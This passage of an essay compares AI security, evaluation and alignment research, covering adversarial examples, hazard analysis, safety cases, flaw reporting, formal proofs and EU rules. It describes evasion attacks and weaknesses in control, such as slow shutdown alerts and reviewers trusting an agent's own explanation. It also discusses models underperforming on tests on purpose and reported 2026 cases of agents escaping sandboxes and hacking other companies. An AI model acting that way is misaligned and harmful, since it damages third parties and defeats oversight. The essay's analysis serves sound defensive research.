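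None of these studies measured the division between evaluation, security and alignment. To do that, a study would have to include the big security conferences and the evaluators' own reports, and label the three kinds of work separately.

### Adversarial examples, discovered twice

There is better evidence about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a machine learning system fail, such as a photo of a school bus that a program labels "ostrich" after changes too small for a person to see. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations to sort papers into groups and found one group of 4,406 papers almost entirely on this subject. The most cited were two machine learning papers that Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues published in 2014 and 2015. Toner and Acharya describe these as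 among the first to introduce the concept, and found almost no papers in the related groups before 2014.

Security researchers had by then been working on the problem for ten years because of spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game in which the spammer changes his messages to get past the filter. A simple filter might give each word a number of points and block any message that scores more than 4. If "free" is worth 3 and "winner" 2, a message with both scores 5, and the filter blocks it. But if "meeting" is worth −2 because it mostly appears in honest mail, the spammer can add it to lower the score to 3, and the message gets through.

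The same arithmetic can fool a program that recognises images. Suppose the program multiplies each number *x*ᵢ in the image by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Let each lie between 0 and 1, and let each weight be 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every number by just 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by

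150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about √150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.04, so ordinary noise rarely fools such a program, though a deliberate change easily can. Real neural networks do more than add up weighted numbers, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued in 2015 that these networks behave enough like such a program for the attack to work.

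The two lines of research reached much the same attack in 2013. In September Battista Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, presented a paper on what they called evasion attacks. They calculated which changes to an input would most affect the program's output, and used those changes to disguise malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. In December Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying how neural networks represent images, posted the first version of their paper. They too calculated small changes that would produce a wrong answer, apparently without drawing on the security research.

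In 2018, Biggio and Fabio Roli published a history of the subject that traced it to the spam filters of 2004 and connected the two lines of work. Biggio had an obvious interest in getting credit for the earlier research, but the publication dates support him. This was a parallel invention, like coverage-guided fuzzing. The later work on neural networks grew so large that a citation search can easily miss where the subject began.

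The separation probably did some harm. Security researchers expect an attacker to study a defence and adapt to it, as the spammers did. In 2018 Anish Athalye and two researchers with backgrounds in computer security, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine new defences from a leading machine learning conference, and got past six of them completely and one partly. It is hard to know whether earlier contact between the fields would have produced better defences, since the problem has proved difficult for everyone, but it might have produced better tests of them.

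### One problem, several names

The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper included shared terminology among the priorities for AI security. It would help because a researcher who searches for only one of the names in this table may miss much of the work on the problem.

| Problem | Usual name in security | Name elsewhere in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| An input designed to make a model fail | Evasion attack | Adversarial example |
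| Bad behaviour that appears only after a hidden signal | Backdoor | Sleeper agent |
| A model that works against the company running it | Insider threat, AI self-attack | Scheming, sabotage |
| Attacking a system to find its faults | Penetration testing | Red-teaming, stress-testing |

The names sometimes reflect different assumptions. An insider threat is somebody a company has trusted with access, so the term directs attention to permissions and records of who did what, while "scheming" directs it to the model's goals and how it acquired them. A company would want both kinds of research, because good permissions limit the damage if training fails.

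Two groups can also use the same word for different things, which is probably more dangerous than using two words for one thing. To a security company, red-teaming can mean attacking an organisation as a real enemy would, through its staff and buildings as well as its computers. In research on language models, it often means trying to make a model produce something harmful. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* warns that borrowing terms from established fields without those fields' rigour can give people a false sense of safety. VIPER's buyers had a similar problem with the word "verified".

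### Contact and confidentiality

Researchers at competing organisations do work together. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published their findings. That year Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which examined whether this training makes models less likely to scheme. Apollo is known for testing models for deception, so the paper brought together people from evaluation and alignment. *AI Security Priorities* is better evidence of collaboration with security researchers. It lists Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group known for its work on AI control, as an author alongside employees of RAND, Irregular and the security company Palo Alto Networks.

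A few joint papers show that the three kinds of research are close enough for people to work together, but they can't establish how often this happens. The barriers around companies may be more serious than those between the fields.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term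 interests.

OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", called the matter a breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Chan, the company gave no more detail than that. Without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

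Even if OpenAI was entirely justified in dismissing the researchers, the case matters here because Korbak and Balesni, like Moon, Cohn and Clarke in the earlier cases, were carrying knowledge between groups that would otherwise have had less contact. METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent that investigation. But the three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged its staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

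Nobody has measured whether that happened, but helping evaluators does conflict with protecting information. A full account of how an AI agent broke into another company's servers could help the next attacker, so security researchers in particular would want some of it kept private. Evaluators need many of the same details to judge whether such a break-in could happen again. If employees can't tell in advance which details they may pass on, the cautious ones will probably share less than the rules allow.

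## Older methods that AI research has borrowed

AI safety researchers have borrowed freely from older engineering fields. They took hazard analysis from system safety, safety cases from the nuclear and defence industries, flaw reporting from computer security, and formal verification from hardware and software engineering. They cite the older work, so they did not invent these methods independently. But they had to adapt each method to AI, and none is yet as routine there as formal proof is for checking the arithmetic in Intel's chips.

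### Hazard analysis for systems that learn

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University helped bring STPA, Leveson's method of treating accidents as failures of control, into machine learning. An early study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), identified STPA as one of two safety techniques worth trying. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, then tried both techniques on text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. They analysed how a company prepares the training data, how it combines the model with safety filters, and how a film-maker uses the result.

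The other technique was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst lists how each step of a process could fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and gives priority to the failures with the highest products. For example, a failure with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120.

Each method took 10 to 12 hours to apply to one stage. FMEA identified 47 possible failures and STPA identified 47 unsafe commands, and the two lists partly overlapped. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA identified problems that could arise between teams, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

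This is good evidence that trying STPA on AI takes little effort. It is weaker evidence that the hazards matter, because the researchers could compare their list only with problems that others had already reported, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

They had left both methods unchanged. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA after applying it to three systems: a program that warns doctors of infections in premature babies, one that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic, and another text-to-image product. Developers choose a model's data and design but can't directly choose what it learns, whereas a mixer's designers can specify exactly what its controller does. The paper therefore analyses the whole process of developing and using a model.

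They also found that a program's place in the control structure can depend on a hospital's rules. The infection warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if they have to act on it, the program is in effect controlling them. A model's abilities can also change whenever its developers retrain it, so an analysis that was correct at release may not remain so. *RL-STPA* (2026) likewise reinterprets the method's steps for programs that learn to control something by trial and error.

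Roel Dobbe, one of the three, has a broader complaint about AI safety research. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by 96 experts in January 2025, defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) replied that this describes a model's reliability rather than safety. His counterexample is that weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

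Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical jobs need simpler models. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but it doesn't help much when a company has already given a general-purpose model access to its own code.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed just such a company. They invented a typical AI developer from public documents, gave it AI agents that write its code, and applied STPA and two related methods. The hazards they found included these:

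- The published rules name somebody who can widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it again.
- An order to shut down an agent may come too late. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the agent runs a command every ten seconds, it will have run 180 commands by then.
- Human reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, so they may check only that the code does what the explanation promises.
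- Agents gradually write more of the tests and documents that people use to judge later agents.

Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these hazards. But a real company may have given someone the power to narrow a model's use without publishing that fact. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also used a language model to suggest many of the scenarios, which could have skewed the list.

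A more serious limit is that one of the three methods assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors breaks that assumption. Researchers in AI control assume the opposite, so a company would want both kinds of analysis. It would also have to pay for both, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

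### A safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case might have helped with the Therac-25, because AECL's analysts would have had to write down their claim that testing had removed the programming errors, along with their evidence for it. A reader could then have asked to see the tests.

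In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed four arguments an AI company could make that its model is safe: the model can't do the harm; safeguards prevent it from doing the harm; it could do the harm but won't; or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made safety cases a research programme in the same year. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explains that tests of what a model can do were enough for the models of the time, because they lacked the abilities needed for the worst harms. The institute wanted to work out the arguments for stronger models in advance. Its alignment team also writes outline safety cases to find gaps in current methods. UK AISI expects to turn many of those gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in existing fields.

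The most detailed early example came from the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a company could argue that its model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One part of the argument is that the model can't help an untrained person match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company would test this with exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a computer system. The conclusion depends on several claims:

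| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, and plans to revise the case or withdraw the model | Harm comes too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| The company has considered the easiest dangerous attacks | Outside experts and government advice | Some methods of attack are secret |
| The exercises resemble real attacks, and the pass mark is right | Experiments with people of known skill; expert opinion | The company chooses exercises its model is bad at |
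| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results and independent review | Somebody ran or read the tests wrongly |
| The testers saw the best the model can do | Records of their attempts, and extra training on the exercises | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

Writing the argument out like this makes its weak points easy to see. All five claims have to be true, and if each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as simply true or false, and suggest that later work add probabilities. They also leave some claims as assumptions, including that they have thought of every reason why a test might understate a model's abilities. Their list of reasons could be incomplete, as AECL's first fault tree was.

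Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that the template puts evidence directly under the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument to connect the two. That argument would be hard to supply, because monitoring can show that the company would notice a new attack but not that the attack won't happen.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could still describe AI systems that attack on their own as speculative. After the break-ins of 2026, a company would struggle to make the template's main argument, that an AI system lacks this ability, about its strongest agents.

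It would then need an argument based on safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes both kinds of argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safeguards argument for an imaginary company. A red team tries to get past the safeguards and records how long it takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The company then estimates how many attackers the delay would deter.

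Suppose an attack takes a novice 50 weeks without the model and 20 weeks with an unprotected one. If one person in the world would spend 50 weeks on the attack and ten would spend 20, releasing the unprotected model raises the number of serious attempts from one to ten. If safeguards add 25 weeks, and two people would spend 45, the number drops to two. Clymer and colleagues use curves instead of single numbers because the chance of success rises gradually with extra time. The estimates of how long people would persist come from experts and are probably the weakest part of the calculation.

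This safety case needs all three kinds of AI research. Evaluation researchers measure the model's abilities, security researchers attack the safeguards, and alignment researchers study the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. The document could work as a boundary object, with each group filling in its own part. It could also let each group assume that another had checked the parts it did not understand.

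The York researchers' main criticism is that most AI safety cases address only the moment of release. In other industries, they write, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. Goemans and colleagues had said that they covered only the decision to release, since a complete case did not seem feasible. But a case limited to public release would not have covered the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026.

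### Reporting flaws in models

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program often tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details after it passes. Security researchers themselves brought this practice to AI. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT eventually printed pieces of its training data, including people's contact details, when told to repeat one word forever. They reported the flaw to OpenAI in August, waited 90 days and published in November.

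That worked because the researchers knew the custom and OpenAI was willing to listen. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who included specialists in software security, machine learning and law, wanted something more dependable. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report form, and programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. It also proposed a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

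AI flaws don't fit the older custom perfectly. A hole in a program usually has a location, and a repair closes it. A model may misbehave once in a thousand attempts, and further training may only make that rarer. If the company's engineer tries such a case 100 times, she has less than a 10% chance of seeing the problem:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

She would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. A report therefore has to include both how to cause the problem and how often it appears. Otherwise the company may honestly reply that it can't reproduce the fault, as AECL told its hospitals.

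Companies accepted some of this quickly. OpenAI's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, covered ordinary security holes in 2023 but excluded ways of getting a model to break its rules. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for a method that reliably defeated their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. These offers were much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted. They would not pay somebody who found, for example, that a model gives bad medical advice to one group of patients, although that is also a flaw.

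Nobody has tested the full proposal, so its drawbacks are uncertain. Open invitations attract many worthless reports, and a shared system would need to keep a working attack secret until every company had dealt with it. But critics of Longpre and colleagues should also weigh how a safety case can depend on flaw reports. The imaginary company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays for reports and even buys attacks on black markets. It updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and its argument that the risk stays low depends on hearing about new attacks in time.

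### Proofs without a specification

In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues proposed what they called guaranteed safe AI. Goemans and colleagues describe it as a family of approaches that aim at "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". The co-authors included people who knew formal verification and people who knew machine learning. Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett had built verification tools, and Christian Szegedy's 2013 paper had made adversarial examples famous among machine learning researchers.

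A guarantee would need a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that connects the two. In its simplest form the verifier would prove that

P(unacceptable outcome) ≤ ε

for some very small number ε, assuming that the model of the world is right. Intel's engineers had to describe only a circuit and its neighbours. Dalrymple and colleagues would have to describe whatever part of the world the AI system can change.

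Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can prove an AI system won't harm a person or a society, because proofs work on symbols and nobody can describe a human body or a society precisely enough in them. Fetzer had made a similar point about programs in 1988, but the problem is harder for AI. Engineers knew what result the Pentium should give when it divided. The same answer about a chemical can help a student or a poisoner, so a specification that covers only the text can't separate harmless answers from harmful ones.

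The objection is strong against a proof that a general-purpose model is safe, but weaker against a narrow guarantee. An engineer can specify that an artificial pancreas must stop giving insulin when the patient's glucose falls below a set level without a complete theory of the human body, though somebody still has to choose that level. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that device makers keep a register of every assumption behind a proof, and run monitors in the finished device to check the ones they could not prove. This extends Intel's practice from simulation to the device in use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan doubt that formal methods will cope with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

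Proofs themselves now take far less time and labor to produce. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) described the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher finished in 11 days. By comparison, Avra Cohn needed six months for the smaller of her two VIPER proofs, and Intel's proofs for one part of the Core i7 took about twenty person-years.

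This removes much of the obstacle that stopped VIPER. It also weakens De Millo and colleagues' complaint that verifications are too long and dull for anyone to bother with, because agents can do the tedious work and a computer does the checking. But people still have to read and agree on the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Nobody has a similarly short, precise statement of what counts as harm. An AI system could draft many specifications quickly, but a person would still have to choose one.

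Proofs that take little work to produce will probably help first with the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox, the restricted environment in which a company tests an agent. Engineers can exactly state a requirement such as "the agent can connect only to these three addresses." But the specification can still be wrong. A proof that Hugging Face's login system admitted only users with valid credentials would still have held when OpenAI's agents used stolen ones.

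### One European code and few standards

The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Arb Research lists four of five large AI companies as bound by the code, though xAI is bound only by the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign.

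The chapter gives the three kinds of AI research a reason to work together. A company that signs must identify a model's serious risks, evaluate the model, protect it from theft, and explain in one report, similar to a safety case, why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the chapter, security staff must also guard against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, which gives them a reason to talk to alignment researchers.

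The code could still divide safety from security, because it puts their measures under separate commitments, and a company may give each to a different department. Dobbe saw a related problem in an early draft. Separate working groups had written the technical and non-technical parts, and he thought the text kept them apart even though safety depends on how they interact. The final chapter at least puts both in one document. Carlucci and colleagues say that neither the code nor California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

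They also suggest a way around the conflict between openness and confidentiality. Companies would publish summary figures, such as the average time between an alert and a response, while an auditor would see the full data in confidence. Companies would have to publish these figures regularly, because a safeguard that worked in January may have dozens of exceptions by June.

A code that lists what a company must do doesn't necessarily set how well the company must do it. Aircraft makers have DO-178C for setting that standard, and car makers have ISO 26262. Carlucci and colleagues write that no established risk-management standard exists for general-purpose AI. AI companies define their own danger levels, such as "AI Safety Level" and "Critical Capability Level". Feakins, Habli and Morgan compare these with the integrity levels used in other industries, but those integrity levels are usually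 backed by industry standards. A buyer can't learn much about one company's model from another company's levels.

Dobbe warns that technology companies dominate the European bodies now writing AI standards, and that product standards tend to concentrate on technical measures. Choosing a measure too early is also risky. Since 1992, aviation has used MC/DC to judge whether testing is good enough, and the measure's loophole remains. If regulators required a certain score on a particular AI test, companies would have good reason to improve that score but little reason to look for a better test.

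### The 2026 break-ins and the Pentium recall

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly before the end of the month. The incidents are the most obvious candidates so far for a failure that affects AI the way the division bug affected chips.

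Intel had to replace its faulty chips, at a cost of about 4% of its 1994 revenue, but the agents' victims were other organisations, which had no product to send back. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine at the 3% cap would be a smaller share of revenue than Intel's charge. The Commission may also never impose one, as some lawyers think an exemption for research means the law doesn't cover such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

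Customers also had more power over Intel than the public has over AI companies, because they could reproduce the fault in its chip at home. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can rerun the tests in which the agents escaped, so the public depends on what the companies and the evaluators they invite publish.

Intel could spend its money on proving arithmetic circuits correct because universities already had methods for doing so. An AI company can buy better sandboxes, tighter permissions and faster monitoring today, but nobody knows how to prove that a model won't try to break out.

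The Therac-25 is the closer comparison for now. Patients and hospitals suffered first, the manufacturer controlled most of the information, and most of the pressure to change came from a regulator.

It is too soon, after only a few months, to conclude that the break-ins have changed nothing. The best public evidence that the recall had changed Intel's standards came only in 2001, when Bentley described an extremely rare multiplication fault as a possible cause of another recall. Comparable evidence from an AI company would be a decision to delay a valuable model because of an escape route that no agent had yet used.
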